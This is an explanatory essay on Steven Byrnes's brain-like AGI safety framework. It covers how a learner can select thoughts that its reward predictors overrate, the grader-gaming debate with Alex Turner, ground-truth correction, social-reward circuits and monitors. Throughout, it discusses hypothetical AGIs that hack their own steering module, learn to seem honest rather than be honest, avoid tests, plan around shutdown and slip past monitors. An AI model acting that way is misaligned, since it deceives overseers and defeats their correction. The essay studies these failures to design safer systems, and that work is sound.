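Byrnes suggests thinking of the learner and the steering module as two connected gears in one machine, rather than as the crafty learner and gullible module that the word "game" implies. Suppose the learner produces the thought "I will alter my steering module". The assessors fill in the scorecard, the module's fixed rules return a strongly positive verdict, and the system goes ahead. In his view, the learner has not outwitted the module, because the module has no understanding of the world or goals for the future and has applied its rules exactly as written.

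The learner also has no source of wants separate from its innate drives. Byrnes traces both a hunger striker's hunger and his wish for freedom to innate drives, even though the striker may experience the hunger as an intrusion and the wish as his true self. He adds that if the reward for MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would not develop a goal such as fighting for justice.

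The objection matters in practice because a designer who expects a rebellious learner will look for hostile intent, and would find none in Ned's closed eyes or the postponed bench test.

Byrnes sometimes writes as if the parts were in conflict. *Reward Is Not Enough* describes "within-brain battles". He knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but a fear that he attributes to his brainstem makes him turn back. Elsewhere he describes the learner and the assessors as working at cross-purposes. These remarks fit the picture of two gears if the conflict is between training signals rather than agents. The assessors are trained for accuracy, but the learner searches for high-valence thoughts and so, as a side effect, for thoughts that the assessors overrate.

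The choice of word matters little to the designers, who wanted a solar cell and instead have a machine with a high score. *The technical alignment problem* considers an AGI whose assessors come to give a higher score to the thought of secretly hacking its own steering module. The new score predicts reward more accurately, because the hack would deliver a lot of it. Byrnes still calls this a bad update, since he judges updates by whether they bring the system closer to what its designers intended.

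The designers may also depend on the scorecard to monitor the system's plans. They might not understand a plan but still be able to read its estimate for "this breaks a human norm". If training has moved the learner towards plans for which that estimate is too low, the people watching the scorecard will approve plans they would otherwise have stopped, even though the learner has not deceived the steering module.

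## Does training the assessors separately stop the gaming?

In Byrnes's design, the learner and the assessors learn from different signals, by different rules. This built-in protection keeps the learner's training from directly inflating the assessors' ratings, but it doesn't stop the learner from finding thoughts that the assessors already overrate.

### Why the two parts need different training

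Byrnes made the argument in reply to a reader who saw no obvious need for two modules, since the learner already gets feedback from ground truth. He asked the reader to imagine being evolution, with two tasks. The first is to estimate how much a course of action would help an animal pass on its genes, and the second is to find courses of action with high estimates.

Learning helps the learner search for good behaviours, because no fixed list could cover every situation. It also helps the assessor estimate their value, because the genome cannot describe most of the things that come to matter in an animal's life. But the two kinds of learning conflict when an estimate is too high. The estimate must fall to become accurate, but lowering it would also lower the learner's score. If the rule that trains the learner could also adjust the assessor, it would soon make the assessor give everything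 the highest possible score. Byrnes concludes that the two need separate training signals and update rules.

He adds that people can wirehead to some extent, that is, get reward by taking control of the machinery that computes it. They don't all do so permanently within five minutes of birth, so something must prevent it. This is evidence that the brain has some protection, but it doesn't show that the protection comes from separate training, because a brain whose assessors never learned anything would also avoid permanent wireheading at that age.

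Byrnes also guesses that a person whose verdict was stuck at its maximum would have a manic episode, in which every idea seems excellent and the person acts on it with enthusiasm. If the verdict were stuck at its minimum, he would expect depression, with each thought dropped as soon as it came. He says he is no expert on either condition. In both cases the verdict would no longer distinguish good thoughts from bad ones, which would be ruinous for an animal that has to choose between them.

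### An example with two settings

Suppose an AGI that designs solar cells has to choose the thickness of a coating, x. The true worth of the cell is 2x − x², which is highest, at 1, when x = 1. The assessor's estimate is

p = 2x − x² + b

where b is a setting inside the assessor, and any total above 1 counts as 1. Both x and b start at zero, so the assessor starts out accurate.

Under a shared rule, each training step moves both settings, x and b, by a tenth of their slopes in the direction that raises p. The slope for x is 2 − 2x, which shrinks as the design improves. The slope for b is always 1, so b rises by 0.1 at every step, regardless of the design. Under separate rules, the learner's training changes only x, and a bench test of each design corrects b.

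| Step | Worth (shared rule) | Score (shared rule) | Worth (separate rules) | Score (separate rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the shared rule, the score reaches its ceiling at the third step, when the cell is worth only 0.74. No small change to either setting can raise the score further, so learning stops. With separate rules, b stays at zero because the tests find no error, and x keeps moving towards the best design.

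The example favors separate training because it supplies a test at every step. In Byrnes's circuit, ground truth may come much later or not at all, and until then the assessor may be training on a copy of its own output.

### Blocked gradients

Machine-learning engineers face the same problem when they use one network's score to train another. They train networks with gradients, which are lists of slopes, one for each adjustable setting, like the 2 − 2x and the 1 in the example. Software computes a gradient by working backwards from the output through every step of the calculation, including, by default, the steps inside every network that contributed. To train an actor on a critic's score, programmers therefore leave the critic's settings out of the update. They can also mark a quantity as a constant, which stops the backward calculation there.

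Temporal-difference learning usually relies on the same technique. It trains an earlier estimate to match a later one, but an algorithm could wrongly close the gap by moving the later estimate towards the earlier one. The program prevents this by treating the later estimate as a constant, so that only the earlier one changes.

Blocking the gradient keeps the actor's training from changing the critic's parameters, but it doesn't correct the errors the critic already has. The actor still learns which changes to its plan would raise the score, including changes that raise it only because the critic is wrong. People who attack image classifiers use the same procedure. They keep the network's parameters fixed and follow the gradient to adjust the pixels until the network confidently mislabels the picture.

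The learner in Byrnes's circuit has less information than such an attacker. It receives an assessment of each thought but no gradients, so it has to find the assessors' errors by trying different thoughts and comparing their assessments.

### Wishful thinking

*Reward Is Not Enough* applies the argument to a whole brain. In the brain of Ned, the camper who met the spider, the gradient ran everywhere, so one fright could weaken both his taste for camping and his ability to recognise spiders. Byrnes calls this failure wishful thinking. To avoid it, he follows AI safety researcher Abram Demski in separating an "instrumental" part, which learns to get reward, from an "epistemic" part, which must not learn to get reward.

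Byrnes thinks much of the brain belongs on the epistemic side. He cites low-level perception, as well as higher visual areas that seem to have their own reward for noticing important things, good or bad. He thinks it makes sense that the hypothalamus and brainstem are hard-coded, since they would otherwise be training on a signal they compute themselves. The amygdala, the ventral striatum and part of the prefrontal cortex help calculate rewards and appear to have their own supervisory signals. These regions matter most here because they include places where Byrnes locates the assessors.

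A young songbird illustrates a different reason for separate signals. The part of its brain that controls the notes should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides between practising and looking for food needs nearly the opposite, because a bird that sings badly has the most to gain from practice. Rewarding improvement wouldn't solve this, since a bird that improves slowly would find practice dull and give up. Byrnes cites Fee and Goldberg (2011) for the view that the bird's brain sends each part its own signal. This supports the general idea that brains train different parts with different signals, but both signals here are rewards, so it doesn't show that a predictor of reward learns separately from the part that seeks it.

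Separate training would also explain why people can't decide what to expect at a gut level. Byrnes's fear on the footbridge comes from one of the systems that, in his words, "we cannot directly intentionally control". In his model, telling himself that the bridge is safe changes the thought that the assessors receive, but not their settings. Dickinson's disgust at the watermelon is a better example, because he had learned it only the night before, whereas a hard-coded reaction to heights could produce the fear on the footbridge without any learned assessor.

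### How search selects errors

Suppose an assessor has finished learning and is right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the learner uses it to compare 1,000 thoughts that are all worth 0, the average score will be about 0, but the highest score will average about 3.2. The learner will then choose a worthless thought that the assessor rates highly, even though it has not altered the assessor.

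In practice some thoughts are better than others. If true worth also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then worth and error together give the scores a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The best of 1,000 scores now averages about 4.6, and half of that is error. In general, the share of a high score that comes from error is

σₑ² / (σ_w² + σₑ²)

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_w that of true worth. Here both are 1, so the share is one half however many thoughts the learner compares.

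| Thoughts compared | Average best score | True worth of the thought chosen | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A wider search still helps in this example, because the chosen thought gets better even as its score becomes more inflated. Decision analysts call this inflation the optimizer's curse. One remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, with less reliable scores shrinking more. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2, with an error size of 0.5, and a strange one scores 3, with an error size of 2. The familiar plan keeps 80% of its score, or 1.6, and the strange one keeps 20%, or 0.6, so the familiar plan now ranks higher.

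The remedy depends on knowing how large the errors are. AI safety researcher Alex Turner discusses this in his essay on systems that score plans, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022). If the reliability estimates contain a large flaw, a search over a very wide range of plans will probably find it.

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous than a bell curve would lead us to expect. Suppose that one thought in 10,000 gets a score of 10 regardless of its actual value. A learner that compares 1,000 thoughts will find such a thought in about one decision out of ten. A learner that compares 100,000 will almost always find one and choose it, since the best of the other scores averages only about 6.2. The chosen thought will then be worth 0 on average, the same as one picked at random. Experimenters have measured a similar decline in AI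 systems that train against learned reward models.

How the learner searches therefore matters a lot. If it stops at the first thought that scores above 2, it will consider about 13 thoughts on average and accept one of the freak scores in about one decision out of 800. Byrnes's picture of human thinking is closer to this than to an exhaustive comparison, because a thought with clearly positive valence tends to persist and start driving action. But valence also trains the learner to repeat thoughts that scored well. A thought that once scored 10 is strongly reinforced, so an error the learner first met by accident could become a habit if nothing corrected the score.

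### Does judging plans mean looking for errors?

Turner's essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, criticise designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor aims only for a high grade, a plan that fools the grader can score higher than any honest plan. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence. He also thought that making the grader smarter along with the actor would not fix the design. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but not if the inventor knows how the checker works and builds the plan to exploit it.

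He illustrates the problem with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, her son comes to care about working hard, while in another he comes to care about how highly she would rate his plans. The two sons behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that keep the boy near the gym slightly higher, and the son who cares about ratings starts to favor those plans. Once he is far more intelligent, he discovers that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees would raise his rating from 9 to 10,000,000.

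The son who cares about work also evaluates plans. In Turner's account, he notices that his friends' talk about a video game will leave him daydreaming in math class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. He uses his evaluations to get work done and isn't aiming for a high evaluation. Turner distinguishes the two motives by imagining a plan that would trick you into expecting fun that you won't have. You would accept the plan if you wanted a high rating, but not if you wanted to have fun.

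*Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* explains how an agent could avoid such tricks without a perfect grader. Suppose an AI wants diamonds, and a plan is so deceptive that the AI would give it an enormous score after thinking it through. The AI can predict that thinking through such a plan would fool it and lead it to make few diamonds. It therefore gives the act of thinking about the plan a low score, −1 in Turner's example, and turns to something else. Byrnes made a related point in 2021 when he said that, if he could rewrite his own brain, he would not train his perception to maximise reward, because he wants to understand the world accurately.

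In Byrnes's design, this defence would also have to depend on the assessors. They must give the thought "this line of thinking will fool me" a low score, and the learner can only have that thought if it knows where its judgement is unreliable. The man who dreams of running a bakery could ask a baker about the hours if he realised that he tends to overrate jobs he has never tried. If he doesn't realise this, his error will bias his search towards the bakery, even though he would hate to be fooled.

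Turner's own sketch of a planner has the same weakness. It starts from a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes, adopts one that increases the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The planner doesn't aim for high predictions for their own sake, but it keeps changes that raise them, and some of those changes will be mistakes. Turner accepts this, but thinks the optimizer's curse is mild in ordinary planning and extreme only in agents that pursue the grade itself or search all possible plans for the highest-graded one.

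Turner's critics doubted that the distinction removes the danger. One replied that planning may be too useful to give up, in which case someone has to work out how to do it safely. Turner answered that he objected only to certain designs, not to planning itself. Another critic argued that strong selection goes wrong whenever its target is off. An agent may trick its grader, or it may acquire values that differ from the ones its designers wanted. This critic said Turner had stressed the danger of graders without weighing it against the danger of wrong values.

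Byrnes similarly thought that Turner's argument applied to simple graders that never update, ignore whether a plan seems "sketchy", and have to evaluate an enormous range of plans. Turner had argued that values can survive small defects. For example, someone who stops salivating at the word "candy" may still love candy. Byrnes replied that a grader can tolerate defects just as well, because one that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them and still work.

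He also thought that replacing the grader with values would hide the conflict. Suppose an AGI values diamonds but understands what counts as a diamond differently from its programmer. If it found an odd way of making what it counts as diamonds, it would regard this as a clever idea, while the programmer would regard it as an exploit. After the two men talked, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. In December 2022 he clarified that he was criticising systems in which the actor optimises mainly or only for the grade, and that a system can contain a grader without being one of these.

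By that definition, a brain-like AGI would not have to be a grader-optimiser. When the man thinks about cake, he wants cake. The valence estimate determines whether the thought continues, but the thought isn't about the estimate. An agent can use its assessors to judge plans without looking for their errors, but it will still select some plans that they overrate, and more of them the more widely it searches. Turner also exempted designs that use grades only as a training signal, but this exemption doesn't fully cover Byrnes's circuit, which uses the same evaluation to train the learner and to choose between its thoughts from moment to moment.

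## When does ground truth correct a flattering prediction?

An overrated thought keeps scoring well until the steering module replaces the assessor's estimate with ground truth. How soon that happens depends on what the module can detect and on whether the learner is still thinking the thought when the correction comes.

### Food that never comes

Suppose the man who loves cake sits at his desk and pictures a slice on its way to him, though nobody is bringing one. The assessor for "about to eat" outputs 0.9, the steering module defers to it, and his mouth waters. As long as he holds the picture steady, the assessor learns nothing because it is training on a copy of its own output.

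Then the module overrides the estimate with a ground truth of zero. With a learning rate of 0.2 (a made-up figure), each full override removes a fifth of what is left:

0.9 → 0.72 → 0.58 → 0.46 → 0.37

If the module never overrides fully but always gives ground truth a weight of 0.2, each step removes a fifth of a fifth, or 4%, of the estimate, which takes about 17 steps to halve. Meanwhile, the daydream keeps most of its effect because the module's signal starts at 0.72.

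The weaker override can still correct the prediction faster. If the circuit updates every 0.3 seconds, 17 steps take about five seconds, whereas full overrides that come once every ten minutes need about half an hour to make the same correction.

The source of the zero is less obvious. The module can detect food in the mouth, but it can't detect that no food is coming. In Byrnes's enzyme example, a rule stops production after a long wait, which makes the ground truth a kind of timer. A ten-minute limit might be sensible for digestion, but if it applied to valence, it would end both the daydream and the plan to order a cake for next week, since neither puts food in the man's mouth within ten minutes.

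*The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* retells a story from the psychiatrist David Burns that may show such a timer at work. As a schoolboy, Burns wanted to join the stage crew for a play but was afraid of heights, so his drama teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. Afterwards he loved working near the ceiling. In Byrnes's reading, the assessors kept predicting danger and the steering module kept deferring to them, until an innate rule shut off the alarm because nothing was happening. The override then corrected the assessors. Byrnes believes this account but admits that it feels like speculation on top of speculation. If he is right, the rule didn't rely on any measurement of the ladder's safety, so it would also have calmed a boy on a rotten ladder.

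Ground truth doesn't always correct a prediction. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes uses the same loop to explain what the blogger Scott Alexander calls trapped priors. If the idea of a spider causes strong arousal, seeing thousands of harmless garden spiders may not change the reaction, because the arousal that the assessor triggers is also the evidence it learns from. A flattering prediction could persist in the same way.

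### Telling a daydream from a plan

A correction affects every active input to the assessor, and the neurons for "cake" are active in both daydreams and real orders. Suppose that in a typical month the man has four daydreams, each ending in an override to zero with a weight of 0.2, and places one real order, which ends in a full override to 0.9 with a weight of 1. If the assessor can't distinguish the two cases, it settles at the weighted average for both, 0.9 ÷ 1.8 = 0.5, which is too high for the daydream and too low for the order.

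The assessor can do better if the thoughts reliably differ. "I have paid the baker" is active only when there is a real order. If the assessor puts all its weight on that idea and none on "cake", both estimates are correct.

A more general cue may also help an assessor distinguish seeing from imagining. According to Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), activity in the visual areas of the cortex has to match input from the eyes when a person attends to what he sees, but is largely disconnected from that input when he imagines something. An assessor whose inputs reflect this difference could learn that imagining food is rarely followed by getting it.

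The same post also describes an arrangement that would prevent such learning. In its example, someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears in the corner of his eye. An assessor that learned at that moment might associate the singer with alarm. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem forces attention onto the spider, and that the assessor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are receiving. During imagination the assessor still produces estimates, but its learning rate is zero. This prevents silly associations, but it would also prevent overrides from lowering the estimates made during a daydream. Byrnes offers this as a toy example and doesn't claim that every assessor works this way.

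The learner can still get some flattering predictions from an assessor that marks down daydreams, because training then favours appealing thoughts that lack the signs of a daydream. For example, "I'll start my diet on Monday" has a date, a method and an intention, like a real plan. The memory of earlier Mondays when the diet didn't happen would expose the thought as a daydream, but the assessor receives that memory only if the learner brings it to mind.

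### Which signals the module can check

| Kind of signal | Example | What corrects the assessor | How long a flattering estimate can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and frequent | Taste, pain | Sensors, within seconds | Until the next bite or bruise |
| Rare | How a new career turns out | A few outcomes, long after the choice | Years |
| Fatal the first time | A fall from a cliff | Nothing afterwards | Until the fall |
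| Avoided by the learner | A bench test the AGI keeps putting off | Nothing while it avoids the test | Indefinitely |

Taste is about the best case for correction by ground truth, but even there it has limits. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes his children, who get grumpy instead of hungry when they skip a meal and are astonished by their first bite, even after years of such bites. A sensor can correct a prediction only after the learner acts, and a poor prediction can delay that action.

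When ground-truth signals are rare, it is hard to tell which thoughts they should correct. A man who opens a bakery learns after a year or so whether he likes running it, and by then he has had thousands of thoughts about it. The thought that persuaded him to open it may not be active when he finds out that he dislikes the work.

Evolution could prepare animals for fatal events, because animals that lacked a useful fear left fewer descendants. The mouse's response to expanding dark shapes presumably evolved this way. Programmers have to write such rules in advance, so they can cover only the dangers they think of. They normally rely on a cruder form of correction, which *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* calls the usual agent debugging loop: train the system, see what it does, and if it misbehaves, turn it off and change something. The loop works well for today's reinforcement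 learning. Byrnes expects it to fail abruptly once a system can foresee the shutdown and plan to avoid it, so programmers might have no chance to correct the system after its first serious failure.

Avoidance can be reasonable. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. A cigarette would give his assessors accurate information about nicotine, but it would also leave him wanting something he now prefers not to want. He calls such avoidance deliberate incomplete exploration. In an AGI, it is good for the designers if the system already wants what they intended, and bad otherwise.

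Ground truth can also correct too much. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes compares a big spider in plain view with one that you know is nearby but can't see. The brainstem can detect only the first. If the steering module treated an empty field of view as proof of safety, four full overrides would cut the fear of the hidden spider from 0.9 to 0.37, just as they cut the daydream, and closing your eyes would reduce the fear too. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids this by letting an assessor feed the reward circuit, so that believing in the hidden spider brings real negative reward. This works only if the module keeps deferring to the assessor while its spider detector detects nothing. A designer would therefore have to decide for each signal whether the lack of a detection is evidence against the prediction, as it is for food after a while but not for spiders.

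### Other people's feelings

The steering module has no sensor for what someone else feels, yet people are pleased when a friend is happy. Byrnes wants to know how a hard-coded circuit could produce that reaction, because he hopes to give an AGI something similar.

His proposal starts with crude detectors in the brainstem for faces, voices and the way people move. When one of them fires, it switches on a flag for "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of one's own species). The flag briefly draws the cortex's attention away from the sensations of its own body, so for a fraction of a second, any feeling the cortex represents is likely to be the other person's. An assessor trained on one's own pleasure and displeasure takes this feeling as input and produces an estimate. Because the flag is on, the steering module treats the estimate as information about someone else.

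Byrnes draws this as a circuit and gives no formula, but its logic is roughly

reward = c × f × a × q

where c is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, a is arousal, which reflects how important the encounter seems, and q is the other person's estimated pleasure (positive) or displeasure (negative).

Sympathy Reward is Byrnes's term for feeling good when a friend is pleased and bad when a friend suffers. In Approval Reward, the other person's feeling is about you, so you feel good when someone you admire is impressed by you and bad when she is embarrassed for you. Byrnes thinks one circuit produces both. Eye contact, or someone walking up and saying "hey", switches on the flag just when that person is thinking about you, so the circuit often responds to how people feel about you. When f is negative, the same circuit rewards enemies' suffering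 and picking fights. Byrnes would keep f positive in an AGI to prevent this, but he worries that a system without a major human emotion might be worse at recognising it in people.

Byrnes is less sure of this circuit than of the assessors, and calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". One reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that people can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier while still opposing his side, which is hard to explain with a circuit that reverses the sign for enemies. Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 2*, the companion post on Approval Reward, said the wish for approval could explain why people keep punishing harmless breaches of custom, such as bad clothes, but doubted that it could explain why they started. Byrnes accepted the point and suggested that social patterns first arise from non-social causes.

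The hard part to correct is q. The assessor that produces it learned from its owner's feelings, for which the body supplies ground truth, but nothing supplies ground truth when it estimates someone else's feelings. Suppose the man believes that his guests loved the cake, when they were only being polite. The assessor's output accurately reflects his thought, but the thought is wrong and the steering module cannot detect the error. His world-model might correct the belief later if he notices the slices left on the plates.

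### Looking away from a friend

Sympathy Reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to think about. Helping the friend ends the unpleasantness, but *Social drives 1* lists five easier ways to end it, each corresponding to a part of the formula.

The simplest way to game the circuit is to think about something else, so that it never runs. A person can also focus on a sufferer's deformities instead of his face, or think of him as an automaton, which reduces *c* to zero. He can see the sufferer as an enemy, which reverses *f* and makes the suffering feel good. He can decide that the sufferer doesn't matter much, which shrinks *a*. Or he can persuade himself that the sufferer is doing fine, which changes *q*. All five are gaming because the sufferer is no better off, and none requires a decision to be callous.

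Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone pays attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine others admiring one's compassion, that anxiety can hold a person's attention on a problem against their wishes, and that love and a general drive to think about people also help. These motives keep attention on the friend, so ordinary perception can correct the belief, but they don't themselves give the module information about how the friend feels.

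Psychologists at USC Dornsife have shown that rewards can create this kind of caring. In their study, published in *Psychological Science*, people began to care more about someone whose joy had become linked to rewards they received themselves, and the effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This result fits a learned reaction that nothing later corrects, but it also fits one that fades slowly, so it doesn't settle how the brain updates such links.

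An AGI with Approval Reward would have a similar problem with its supervisor. The supervisor expresses approval every time the AGI pleases them, but the AGI is being honest only some of those times. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to seem honest, which immediately affects the supervisor's reactions, more easily than it learns to be honest. He has more hope for an AGI that innately dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding. He thinks these drives could develop into pride in being truthful and clear, as he believes they did in him, though he is still unsure how this happens. This approach would also need checking, because an AGI could feel that it understands something when it doesn't.

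Knowing accurately what people feel would not be enough either. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, even if it estimated their pleasure correctly. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to oppose this, because it can also lead to respect for what people want. He argues that there must be some strength of Sympathy Reward high enough to matter but too low to override everything else, though he doesn't know what it is.

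### Whether to keep updating

People keep caring about friends who are out of sight. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* explores this with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers Byrnes a button that will put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien he will never meet and save 100,000 people from HIV. He presses it, but the offers get worse every day. On the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody would ever know if he pressed it.

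Byrnes contrasts himself with an AGI whose reward depends only on what others can observe. Each time this AGI breaks a rule without getting caught, it learns to expect reward from breaking rules unseen. In 2025 he attributed part of the difference to the timing of updates. In his model, the assessor that recognises people learns only while a person is present to the senses. At other times it still affects reward but doesn't change, so being away from people doesn't weaken compassion.

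He qualified this in his 2026 notes, where he concluded that pausing updates alone does not make a system kind, and leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The alien case depends on the reward responding to the belief that the aliens are suffering. A reader of the 2025 post had also objected that for most of history people showed little compassion for slaves they saw every day, and attributed modern compassion more to culture and reasoning. The objection counts against the idea that contact with people is enough to teach compassion, but it doesn't show that a learned reaction would survive constant updating.

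Byrnes calls the general problem the visceral reaction updating dilemma. Suppose a system labels an AGI's statements as honest or dishonest, and an assessor learns a visceral reaction from those labels.

If the assessor keeps updating, the labels will eventually stop matching what the designers meant in some cases. For example, the AGI might explain a new technology that no labeller understands, and the labellers would mark convincing statements as honest. The assessor would learn to favour whatever convinces them, and could lose the aversion to misleading people that it learned from earlier labels. This is an example of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines aim at it.

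If the assessor stops updating, its existing errors remain. Its correct reactions can also go wrong as the AGI keeps learning about the world. The neurons that once represented "misleading someone" may come to represent something else, while the assessor still reacts to them as before. The AGI may also form better concepts to which the assessor has no reaction. *Perils* considers whether the AGI might then form preferences almost at random, dislike everything and do nothing, or become indifferent to people because its new concepts of them start out neutral.

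In the 2025 post, Byrnes calls the first branch over-sculpting and the second under-sculpting. In over-sculpting, training shapes the system's desires to fit the reward signal so closely that they fit its mistakes too. Byrnes doubts that there is a safe point to stop between the two, because stopping early helps only if the system learns the right lesson first. "Don't get caught misleading people" is no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and he expects the AGI to learn it sooner, since people show annoyance as soon as they catch a deception. A system could also have both faults at once, with outdated reactions to some things and badly trained reactions to others.

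People face unfamiliar moral questions too, but they can keep thinking about a case and see how their social instincts respond. A reader of *Perils* saw no clear reason an AGI couldn't do the same, since language models already reason in detail about fairly unusual moral cases, using intuitions from training. Byrnes, who had anticipated part of this argument, replied that strange scenarios aren't really new to language models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, and that truly new situations will arise.

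In 2026 he wrote that both options felt unacceptable and that he had kept rejecting each in turn. He now thinks the answer is mostly to keep updating, because people already live with that risk. He would reduce it by using the first brain-like AGI as an adviser on how to handle more dangerous AI, before anyone deploys the technologies that would make the labels fail. He concedes that this only delays the problem, because hard thinking about philosophy can also upset a system's concepts. Beyond that, he trusts the AGI to foresee threats to what it values and guard against them, much as he avoids cigarettes. This helps only if its values are good by the time it starts guarding them, since an AGI that had learned to value Hugh's applause would protect that just as carefully.

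Continued updating also limits what early training can achieve. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* compares programmers to parents whose children move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. Byrnes thinks that after an AGI has spent a long time in the real world, its behaviour will depend on its reward function and that world, and very little on its "childhood environment". Good early training would therefore not make up for poor ground truth later.

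### Labels and pauses

People can supply the ground truth where no sensor exists. Programmers can choose an AGI's assessors, and Byrnes suggests some for safety ("this plan deceives nobody") and perhaps some for the task ("this plan leads to a better solar cell"). For the deception assessor, people could watch many videos and mark the moments when someone deceives someone else.

Such labels may teach the AGI the wrong thing. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers an AGI meant to want human flourishing, and asks how anyone would know that the labelled neurons represent flourishing rather than a person saying the words "human flourishing" in a video. The videos also show other people's conduct, so an AGI meant to dislike deceiving people might instead come to dislike all deception by anyone, and take drastic steps to stamp it out. Byrnes doesn't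 know how to turn labels on other people's behaviour into a preference about the AGI's own. Labelling the AGI's own actions would avoid that difficulty, but the labellers would mark only the lies they noticed.

Programmers could instead look for the AGI's concepts of emotions such as joy and distress in its world-model and label them directly. Byrnes leans towards this for an artificial version of the social drives, but the labels would go out of date as the world-model changed. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* questions whether people could keep up with millions of changing entries, and warns that a company that kept pausing its AGI to inspect it would lose to a less careful rival.

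The way the steering module combines the assessors' scores can prevent some errors. Suppose an ordinary plan scores 0.8 on each of four safety assessors and 0.8 on solar-cell quality. A second plan scores 0.7 on three of the safety assessors, 0.1 on "nobody gets hurt" and 5 on solar-cell quality. If the module adds the scores, the second plan wins by 7.2 to 4.0. Byrnes would prefer diminishing returns or minimum scores, and a minimum of 0.5 on each safety assessor would rule out the second plan. That minimum would not stop a dangerous plan that the "nobody gets hurt" assessor mistakenly scored above 0.5.

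Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when the AGI's preferences are breaking down. The assessors might become uncertain or disagree in new ways. The module's verdict might swing between better and worse than expected as the AGI considers different sides of one plan. Or the world-model might settle into a state that it had rated as very unlikely. (Experiments with several evaluators at once have tested whether disagreement is a useful warning.)

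Deciding what should happen next is harder. The monitor could force the valence down, so that the AGI drops any thought flagged as too strange. An AGI that did this all the time would get nothing done, and its programmers would probably keep lowering the monitor's sensitivity until the AGI became useful, perhaps to an unsafe level. The monitor could instead shut the system down and let people assign the thought a value, but they would have to understand it first. Or the AGI could want to ask for guidance when it is unsure, as a helpful person would. This could work much better, because the AGI would use its full intelligence to explain the problem. But the desire to ask is also a learned preference, and may fail in the same unfamiliar cases. The AGI would have to judge, for example, whether a drunk supervisor's answer counts, or whether it had asked a leading question.

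All these pauses depend on something looking unusual. The man's plan to open a bakery would not trigger one, because cake, guests and praise are familiar to him and his assessors agree about them. If the monitor also lowers the valence of strange thoughts, training will steer the learner towards overrated thoughts that don't trigger the monitor.

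## Can people and animals change their own innate signals by thought?

People can't end hunger by imagining a meal, but their expectations do change how much a burn hurts, and perhaps how the gut responds to food. These effects allow a rough check on Byrnes's circuit, because an experimenter can create a false expectation, keep the real event the same and measure how the brain and body respond. Experimenters can map the results onto his diagram only loosely, since no scanner shows which signals belong to a steering module.

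### Pain

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a plain cream presented as a painkiller. In a typical experiment, volunteers receive the same heat with and without the placebo and rate the pain each time.

Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018), in *Placebo Effects on the Neurologic Pain Signature*, pooled brain scans of 603 healthy people from 20 such studies. They compared people's pain ratings with the neurologic pain signature, a pattern of brain activity that rises with the strength of a painful stimulus and responds little to other unpleasant events. Placebos lowered the ratings by about 11 points on a 101-point scale but hardly changed the signature. The table gives the effects in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared.

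| What the experimenters did | Change in reported pain | Change in the pain signature |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a placebo (all 20 studies) | −0.66 | −0.08 |
| Lowered the heat by 0.4°C (separate study) | −0.63 | about −0.4 |
| Gave the opioid remifentanil (two of the 20 studies) | −0.77 | −1.10 |
| Gave a placebo (the same two studies) | −0.79 | −0.11 |

Placebos reduced pain ratings by about as much as 0.4°C of cooling would, but reduced the signature response by only about as much as 0.1°C would. If the signature is close to what Byrnes calls ground truth, the false forecast changed how people judged the pain but left the sensor reading almost unchanged. Alternatively, some people may have felt the same pain and reported less of it. Zunhammer and colleagues rated the risk of that kind of bias as high for the pain reports and low for the scans.

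A larger single experiment gave the same result. Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024), in *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, scanned 392 people who had been given the same cream twice, presented once as "Prodicaine" and once as a control. Reported heat pain was about 30% lower with Prodicaine, but the data favoured no effect on the signature by 23 to 1. A different brain pattern, which tracks influences on pain other than the strength of the stimulus, did fall. The relief also extended to pressure pain, although the training had used only heat.

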